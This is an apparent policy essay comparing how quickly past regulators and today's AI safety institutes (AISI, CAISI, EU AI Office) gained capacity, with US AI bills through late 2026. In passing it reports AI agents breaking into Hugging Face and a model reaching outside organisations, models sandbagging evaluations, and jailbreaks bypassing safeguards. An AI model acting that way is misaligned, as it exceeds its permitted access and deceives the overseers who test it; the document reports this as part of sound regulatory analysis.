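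The state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation applied in December 2010 to build the first two reactors at Barakah. The regulator granted the construction licence in July 2012, after about 18 months of review and less than three years after the law. The government had chosen a South Korean design that the Korean regulator had already assessed for a domestic plant, so the Emirati staff could concentrate on what was different at Barakah, such as the heat, the sand and the warmer seawater for cooling.

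The UAE's nuclear regulator issued its first operating licence in February 2020, more than ten years after the law was passed. That fits the IAEA's estimate of 10 to 15 years for a first nuclear programme. Builders needed most of those years to construct the plant, and the owner then postponed the start from 2017, partly because its operators needed more training. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the view that time limits regulatory capacity. The regulator used the interval to inspect construction and train Emiratis, who made up most of its staff by 2020.

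The plant's record since then is reassuring but short. In 2011, two years after the regulator's founding, international reviewers organised by the IAEA had found that it was making good progress. A sceptic could reply that the same government owned the plant and appointed the regulator, and that companies and campaigners there rarely challenge official decisions in court. An American agency would probably have needed longer to document the reasons for its decisions.

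The Emirates could shorten the building time by buying expertise because there was a world market in experienced nuclear regulators. Travers already had decades of experience when they hired him. Once the first few countries have built AI regulators, others could shorten their own B in the same way, if the first few lent or lost staff to them.

### Forty years with an unworkable law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate industrial chemicals, and even to ban them. But the EPA could rarely use this power on the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market, which companies could keep selling without proving them safe.

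Two legal conditions limited the EPA most. Before it could make a company test a chemical, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a great deal of it, which was hard to do without test results. To restrict a chemical, it had to find an unreasonable risk and then choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with it. Read strictly, that phrase required the EPA to analyse every milder option and explain why it would not be enough.

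The EPA spent about ten years building a case against asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act and banned most uses in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, ruling that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome alternatives. Asbestos was one of the best-studied causes of cancer, so the EPA had little hope of defending bans on more obscure chemicals, and it largely stopped trying. Over the Act's first 40 years, the agency restricted only about five existing chemicals.

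The EPA's record under the Toxic Substances Control Act is the clearest peacetime example of a regulator failing to gain capacity over time. By 1991 the agency had 15 years of experience with the law, plenty of scientists and strong evidence, but the legal test made them almost useless. Congress did not change the test until 2016.

The 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" condition, made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required it to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. But the EPA finished only one of its first ten evaluations within the legal limit of three and a half years, and it did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported, until March 2024. The main remaining obstacle was a shortage of staff, which Congress could also have fixed, because the EPA's workload had grown much faster than its budget. The two administrations of that period also disagreed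 about how broadly to define a chemical's risks, so officials had to redo some of their work.

### Rules that missed their dates

The Dodd-Frank Act also required financial regulators other than the CFPB to write hundreds of rules, many within a year or 18 months. The law firm Davis Polk, which tracked the rulemaking, counted 398 required rules. By July 2012, two years after the signing, 221 deadlines had passed and the agencies had missed 140 of them, or 63%.

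A regulator can miss most of its deadlines without working slowly on any single rule. Suppose an agency must write 40 rules, each takes one team a year, and it has ten teams. It will need four years, so if Congress sets a one-year deadline for all the rules, 30 will be late. Several agencies were in roughly this position. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had to supervise the market for swaps, which are contracts that banks and companies use to trade financial risks. That market was several times larger than the futures market the commission already oversaw. The commission asked for $308 million for 2012 and received $205 million.

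Courts added to the delay. In July 2011 an appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule because the agency had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects. A court overturned an important commodities rule the following year. Regulators responded by spending longer on economic analysis, which made later rules more likely to survive legal challenges but also delayed them.

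Other Dodd-Frank rules needed several agencies to agree. The Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, needed five. It was due in October 2011, and they finished it in December 2013. The SEC took until 2022 to finish a rule requiring companies to recover bonuses based on faulty accounts, too long for a shortage of skill to explain. Political support for the Act had faded, and companies affected by an unfinished rule had an incentive to prolong the argument.

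The CFPB met its deadline for mortgage rules under the same Act, which suggests that its steady budget and single director helped. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Congress gave the bureau two and a half years to write them.

### The six cases side by side

For past cases, the length of W can vary enormously depending on the starting point. The table starts it at the crisis or serious proposal that led to the law. This gives ten weeks for airport security, but screeners had been failing official tests since 1978, so 23 years would be equally defensible.

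| Case | W (waiting time) | B (building time) | Resources | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transportation Security Administration | 10 weeks from the 2001 attacks | 1 year to staff passenger screening | From 12 staff to over 56,000; $741 million recruitment contract | Met hiring deadlines, but screeners kept missing threats in tests |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 22 months from the crash of September 2008 | 18 months to first new rules; 2 years to first public penalty | Over 750 staff by the end of 2011; about $329 million planned for 2012 | Clean accounts; found misconduct through its own examinations |
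| Drug-review fees | About 20 years from early complaints of slow reviews | About 5 years to meet the main targets | Roughly 600 extra reviewers | Reviews 14 months shorter by 2001; disputed effect on safety |
| UAE nuclear regulator | 18 months from the 2008 policy | Under 3 years to a construction licence; over 10 to an operating licence | Experienced foreign staff and an existing reactor design | Good international review; short operating record |
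| Toxic Substances Control Act | About 5 years to the 1976 law; 40 more to a workable one | Nearly 8 years from the reform to the chrysotile ban | Many scientists, but too few staff for the new duties | About five existing chemicals restricted in 40 years |
| Dodd-Frank rules | 22 months from the crash of September 2008 | 63% of deadlines missed after 2 years; some rules took 12 years | Budgets well below what agencies requested | Courts struck down some important rules |

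These cases support a building time (B) of one to three years for a regulator to make its first binding decisions, if it has usable law, enough money and some experienced people from elsewhere. They also suggest that B is much longer, or at least harder to predict, when the job depends on a difficult technical judgement. TSA filled its posts in a year but still can't detect threats reliably. The FDA reviewed drugs faster almost as soon as it had more staff, but 16 years later researchers were still arguing about whether the new deadlines had made its decisions worse.

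The mandate view explains the failures better than the time view does. A legal test held back the EPA until 2016, and the financial regulators were held back mostly by litigation, fading support and a lack of money. More years under the same conditions would not have helped either much. But supporters of the time view can point out that all the quick successes drew heavily on older institutions, which had taken decades to build their experience.

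Six cases are very weak evidence for any of this. They are famous, and people remember the EPA's chemical programme because it failed. The same selection problem makes histories of emergency agencies misleading. Four of the six cases are American agencies founded or expanded after a public outcry, when recruits and politicians were unusually willing to help. Even with a true success rate of only 50%, three well-funded new agencies picked at random would all succeed within three years one time in eight.

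## What does the record of government AI bodies since 2023 show?

The main British, American and European bodies for frontier AI are all about three years old, so age explains little of the difference between them. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, now AISI, began hiring in June 2023. The US government announced its AI Safety Institute that November. It later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most accounts use, then renamed it again in autumn 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission's AI Office started work in June 2024. AISI received money and the Prime Minister's support but no power over companies. The AI Office had a strong law to enforce but struggled to hire. CAISI had little money, no law of its own and, by 2026, unreliable political support.

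### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When the investor Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair, the UK's science and technology department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused his PhD to take the job. The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister, as Kate Bingham had when she chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, but he also answered to the department's minister.

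The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that after 11 weeks its research team had more than 50 years of combined experience with frontier AI. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years at the end of October, by which time the team's capacity had tripled.

Combined experience overstates the Taskforce's own achievement because it counts what recruits learned in earlier jobs, but it does show how the Taskforce grew so quickly. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, it mostly put existing capacity to use. It hired people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety nonprofits, and let its research director keep his post at Oxford. It also worked with outside groups such as ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for signs that they could copy and sustain themselves. A senior official who had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team moved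 from Downing Street to run the organisation.

The AI Security Institute had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). In August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff among 250 employees, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. An opinion column in Mint put the technical staff at more than 100 in September 2026.

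These figures suggest that growth has slowed. The technical team went from one person to 30 in its first year and tripled over the next 15 months. It may have grown by little more than a tenth in the following 13 months, although "more than 100" could mean 140. The budget may only pay for a team of about this size, or AISI may be running out of experts who will accept its salaries, since many of its staff took a pay cut to join.

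The next few years should help to distinguish between these explanations. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the institute's annual budget. If the technical team starts growing fast again, money was probably the limit. The same government budget set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

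### What AISI tested, and what it has never had to do

By early 2024, less than a year after Hogarth arrived, AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. That May it published its first results, from tests of models already available to the public. Some of the models could provide knowledge useful for causing harm, but they struggled in other areas. Even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, could get past the models' safeguards.

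By its first anniversary in November 2024, the institute had evaluated 16 models. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung describe three methods. Staff put hundreds of automated questions to a model to estimate its abilities quickly. They ask specialists in a particular threat to probe it in realistic scenarios. They also run controlled trials, giving some people access to AI and measuring whether it helps them with potentially harmful tasks.

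By the end of 2025, the total had passed 30 models. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request. Staff had also begun experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

Most of this record comes from AISI's own leaders, but documents from AI companies support part of it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in its own products.

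AISI has done all of this without being a regulator. Companies choose whether to let it test their models, and Ilott and Leung stress that its results are not government safety certificates. Its staff have never had to block a release or defend an order in court against a company that disagreed with their findings. In November 2024 the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Nearly two years later, according to Mint, AISI still had no policing power.

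AISI's speed is therefore good evidence that a government can assemble expertise in about a year, but weak evidence of how long it would take to build a complete regulator. Giving AISI legal powers might even have drawbacks, because its researchers publish joint work with the developers they test, and a company may be less open with a tester that can fine it. A law would secure the access that AISI now gets through goodwill, but it would also require the institute to write procedures, hire lawyers and treat some of its research partners as possible offenders.

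### CAISI's budget and leadership

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AI models became far more capable over the same period. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told Congress that the center could use more resources and that people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector. The sponsor of a pending bill to establish CAISI in law thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year.

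Even so, CAISI has attracted good people. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led a language model alignment team at OpenAI and sat on the British Taskforce's first advisory board. CAISI has had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

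CAISI's political support then weakened. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official claimed that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent institute took over while keeping his existing job, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

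In May the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, deleted its website's description of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. CAISI had previously published several, including studies of Chinese models that anyone can download. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, CAISI was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies.

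By November, CAISI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and money. But a single decision by the administration cut off the public record on which the center's reputation depended. If CAISI cannot publish, its staff may keep getting better at testing while outsiders have no way of knowing.

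### Is the British budget six or eight times larger?

AISI's budget is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press.

They differ mainly because Transformer counts a loan. In addition to the $10 million from Congress, CAISI received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. That makes about $15 million for 2026. AISI's annual budget of £66 million is worth roughly $88 million at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, so

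88 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.9, and 88 ÷ 10 = 8.8.

The Associated Press probably used a slightly lower figure for the British budget or rounded the result. Leaving out the loan makes sense when comparing lasting support. The much larger sums in some reports, such as the £240 million that AISI received in 2025, evidently cover several years.

AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If its funding is about six times CAISI's, it spends up to twice as much per employee, which could pay for better salaries or more computing power. The American economy is nearly eight times the size of the British one, so Congress could easily afford to match AISI's budget.

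### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government acted quickly against a frontier developer when senior officials wanted it to. Citing national security, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, and the company took the models offline. Nearly three weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

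The department already had legal powers over exports, so it did not have to wait for Congress or build a new agency, and B was close to zero for this action. As the mandate view predicts, a government with authority and political will can stop a company from offering a model within days.

CAISI had only a small role in the decision, even though its own department made it. According to Transformer, Fall was briefed on the technical details, and his staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but their evaluation apparently had little influence. The article describes a struggle between the President's chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. CAISI also had a small role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

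Outsiders therefore have little basis to judge whether the restrictions were sensible. Anthropic may have fixed a serious flaw in three weeks, or the danger may never have been great. Financial Express links the restrictions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which would make safety only part of the explanation. A published assessment from CAISI might have helped settle the question, but the administration stopped publication that same month.

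In June 2026 officials had a power they could use immediately, but they made little use of the government's own experts. The Environmental Protection Agency had almost the opposite problem with asbestos, because it had experts and evidence but a law it could hardly use. An emergency order of this kind might still be valuable in a real crisis, but if the government used such orders to supervise a dozen developers for years, the developers would have to guess what it required of them.

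### An AI Office with powers and too few people

The EU gave its AI Office much more authority than AISI or CAISI has. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate their models. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that evaluators can ask for access to source code. If they find a serious risk, the Office can require the developer to reduce it or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

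The Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

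In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, connects the requests with two incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office considered them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If it doesn't, more staff and experience will not help the Office pursue them.

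This quick start followed two years of preparation, and developers' duties began a year before the Office could enforce them. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials say that they spent that year in technical discussions with developers and that they still prefer to try such discussions first. But the Commission adopted its detailed procedures for evaluating models only on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen, 13 days before it could use them.

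Judging documents is also harder than asking for them, and the AI Office has few people who can do it. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would open with more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Transformer counted just over 125 in autumn 2025, and a Commission official told Soares the figure was 145 (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The 2024 figure may have included unfilled posts, but the Office did not grow much in its first two years.

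Of those 145 people, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people on the safety team. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety teams need at least 200 people between them, almost three times as many as they have.

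Political leaders have announced posts faster than they have filled them. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but Soares describes these posts as a proposal that depends on the EU's 2027 budget. In November 2025, the Office had already planned to add another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

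Many of the obstacles to hiring at the EU's AI Office are rules that the EU could change. The publication Transformer found job advertisements offering between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while leading companies pay some technical staff millions. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn, though it has since been filled.

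AISI can pay above usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. This probably explains much of the difference in hiring between AISI and the AI Office, since they recruit from overlapping groups of experts. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and one of the Office's early recruits had come from AISI. Such moves strengthen one agency but weaken the other. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few AI experts to recruit, and changing the hiring rules would only partly solve that problem.

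### Duties that waited for standards

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants, because it was not ready to apply them. Companies can show that such a system complies by following harmonised technical standards, which European standards bodies write through committees of outside experts, but the committees were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that depended on when the standards and the arrangements for checking products against them would be ready.

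EU lawmakers agreed to delay the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

Among the three bodies, the EU is the best evidence for the view that time limits regulatory capacity. It had a law with heavy fines but still could not say in enough detail what companies had to do. Political will also mattered. The EU could have paid more people to draft the standards, or written temporary rules of its own. Some companies and governments also wanted a lighter law, and they could use the late standards as a respectable reason to support a delay.

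Another part of the same amendments suggests that a rule's technical content matters a great deal. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year earlier than most of the high-risk duties, and officials can enforce it without first agreeing on how to measure a system's accuracy or robustness.

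The Act also gave national governments technical work, originally requiring each EU country to set up a regulatory sandbox by August 2026. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* reports that about 70% of them already had one for financial technology, so most could build on existing practice. The others may have lacked the money or expertise to set up even a financial technology sandbox.

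### How long do legislators think it takes?

Legislators make their own rough estimate of B whenever they choose a law's start date. The EU, for example, left two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the date when the AI Office could fine developers of general-purpose models.

New York allowed less time. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law takes effect just over a year later, on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois allowed nearly 17 months for its law on AI in hiring and other employment decisions, which was signed in August 2024 and took effect in January 2026. That law covers discrimination rather than the dangers of frontier models, and the state already had a human rights department to enforce it.

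These periods of one to two years fit the time it took to build the better peacetime regulators. But they are legislators' estimates, and other considerations also affect the dates. Companies need time to prepare and often lobby for more, and legislators like to start laws on 1 January. New York is also assigning oversight to an office inside its existing financial regulator, which takes less time than building a new agency. Legislators can also badly misjudge how long the work will take, as they did with the Dodd-Frank rules.

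### Similar ages, different results

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines |
| Money | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | €46.5 million at the start |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Total staff less than a third of AISI's | About 40 in the AI safety team, most of them technical |
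| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, from five companies | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| Output | Over 30 models tested by December 2025, many results published | Testing continues, but publication stopped in June 2026 | First formal requests for information in August 2026 |

The difference between AISI and CAISI is hard to explain by time, because AISI is only about five months older. AISI also shared its methods. The two institutes agreed to work together in April 2024 and ran several joint tests that year, and AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. Three more years on $10 million a year would probably not have brought CAISI to AISI's level. More experience could not have prevented the administration from removing CAISI's director and stopping its publications.

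Money and political support changed together, though, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. AISI's early success may also be part of why the UK funded it generously. American evaluators can easily move to better-paid jobs at the companies they test, many of which are based in the US. Other US agencies, including the Department of Energy, have relevant experts, so CAISI's small budget understates what the federal government could do.

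CAISI's influence is also hard to see from outside, because it may be finding flaws that it reports only to companies or the White House. Much of what is known about its decline comes from Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also supports AI safety work and may want a stronger center. But other outlets have also reported the fixed budget, the rapid loss of directors and the end of publication.

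The AI Office has powers that AISI lacks, but it needs specialists like AISI's. No government has yet combined such powers and expertise in one body, so nobody knows how long that body would take to make sound decisions about frontier models. The AI Office's quick requests for information suggest that a regulator could enforce simple duties within weeks of its powers taking effect, provided its staff have had time to prepare.

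The same imbalance appears in other countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in testing models, verifying what companies claim and holding them to account. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Several large AI companies contributed to the study. Public documents can also make a country look better prepared than it is, and creating an office is a quick way to do that, so the finding that evaluation is weak is more credible than the finding that institutions are well prepared.

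Some of that weakness would remain even if every country funded its institute as well as the UK does. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. An evaluator would have to examine every step to catch it.

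## Why does the political mandate come late, and does time help to produce it?

Governments tend to give a regulator strong powers only after something has gone wrong, and usually only if someone has already worked out what those powers should be. The waiting time until a sufficient mandate, W, therefore depends partly on luck and partly on preparation. In the United States, the AI incidents of summer 2026 led to hearings, a voluntary agreement with the largest companies and many bills. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills to regulate frontier AI.

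### Problems, proposals and politics

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known explanation of why laws arrive when they do. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and concluded that a new policy needs three things that develop mostly separately. Officials have to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists need a workable proposal, which may circulate for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. Politicians have to be willing to act, and an election can change that overnight. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, and it may close within months.

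Suppose that each year there is a 60% chance that legislators see a danger as urgent, a 50% chance that a workable bill exists and a 30% chance that the people who control the votes want to act. If these chances are independent, a law passes in 9% of years and the average wait is about 11 years. Always having a bill ready would double the yearly chance to 18% and halve the wait. In reality, a disaster makes a danger look urgent and politicians more willing to act at once, so the lack of a bill does the most harm when a law could otherwise pass.

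Kingdon's account explains laws better than it predicts them. Once a law has passed, anyone can say that a window was open, but it is much harder to tell beforehand whether a particular scandal will open one.

### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

A bill to replace America's weak food and drug law of 1906 reached the Senate in 1933, but four years later Congress still had not agreed on a new law. In autumn 1937 a company in Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not checked whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths.

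The 1933 bill did not require companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, which is the requirement that would have done most to prevent those deaths. Years of drafting had given legislators a bill to add it to, but they wrote this requirement, one of the bill's most important parts, in a hurry after the disaster.

The 1962 law also began with a different problem. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high, and introduced a bill in 1961. Other senators had largely gutted the bill by July 1962, when a newspaper reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. Congress then unanimously passed a stronger version, and President John Kennedy signed it that October, less than three months after the report.

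The new law made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. That requirement had little to do with thalidomide, a safety disaster that the 1938 law had largely kept out of the country. The law left out Kefauver's proposals on prices. The thalidomide scandal gave Congress a reason to pass the part of an existing bill that it could agree on, even though Kefauver had been trying to solve a different problem.

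W was about five years for the 1938 law and 18 months for the 1962 law when measured from the first bill, but eight months and three months when measured from the scandal. Both laws passed, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a disaster leads to no new law.

### Congress after the Hugging Face break-in

American legislators also had drafts ready in 2026. In June two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have set federal rules for AI developers and blocked state rules for three years. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their draft, two days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) traces this history and that of a rival bill introduced on the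 same day. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists many more. Four of them would do most to create or strengthen a federal regulator:

| Bill | What it would do | Stage by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI bill | Put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
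| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports and outside audits; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee since July |
| American AI Security Act | Require the National Security Agency to review the most powerful models before release | In two committees since November |

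The Hugging Face break-in added urgency but did not get these bills to a vote. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a month later that one congressman wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI systems. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

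Like the 1962 drug law, the AI Kill Switch Act benefited from a scandal that did not closely match its provisions. The bill might not have covered the break-in that made it famous, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

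The CAISI bill had the widest support, perhaps because it would cost little. The committee approved it unanimously but put off the question of funding. Obernolte, its sponsor, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat told colleagues she would have supported the larger sum.

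Even $100 million would have been only an authorisation, which allows Congress to spend money later but doesn't provide any. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte's broader AI bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and that he hopes to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The CAISI bill the committee approved still had the lower figure.

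The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would go furthest towards compulsory testing. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

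If the agency missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model. The 1938 drug law similarly let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time, usually within 60 days. Congress ended this automatic permission in 1962. A new AI reviewer with too few staff would be much more likely to run out of time than the FDA was, so the bill's compulsory review could become a short delay unless Congress also paid for enough evaluators.

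### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump could act without waiting for Congress, but he chose mostly voluntary measures. His executive order of 2 June asked agencies to set up a system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other partners. The order expressly ruled out using this system for compulsory licensing. At the end of September, he and leading AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding". The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. An independent committee is to first meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether the companies have kept the agreement.

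CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump created a task force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. It has 120 days to send him recommendations, so they would be due on 1 February if the period began that day. Its chair, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, has already taken a firmer line than the accord. He said in an interview quoted by MeriTalk (2026) that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents.

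The charter also calls for an assessment of what excessive regulation might do, according to Hindustan Times, so the report could support either side. Trahan criticised the task force for lacking authority from Congress. A task force can still contribute to a mandate by agreeing on a problem and proposing a remedy, but a president can also request a report to postpone a decision. The evidence so far fits both explanations.

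### What the elections changed

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll doesn't show that AI was the main issue of the election, because voters could name several major factors, and many were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models.

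Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supported an AI bill they would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers:

- In the Senate, 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans.
- In the House, 290 − 259 = 31 Republicans.

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto" but said he would probably make deals eventually. A regulator's supporters could ask for funding or powers for it in return for their votes on bills the government can't do without, such as the annual budget laws. Funding for CAISI might be easier to win this way than a power to block models, since Trump has been less hostile to testing than to compulsory rules.

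The elections also strained the partnership behind the FRONTIER Act. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would give a regulator more to enforce, but it could lose some of the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

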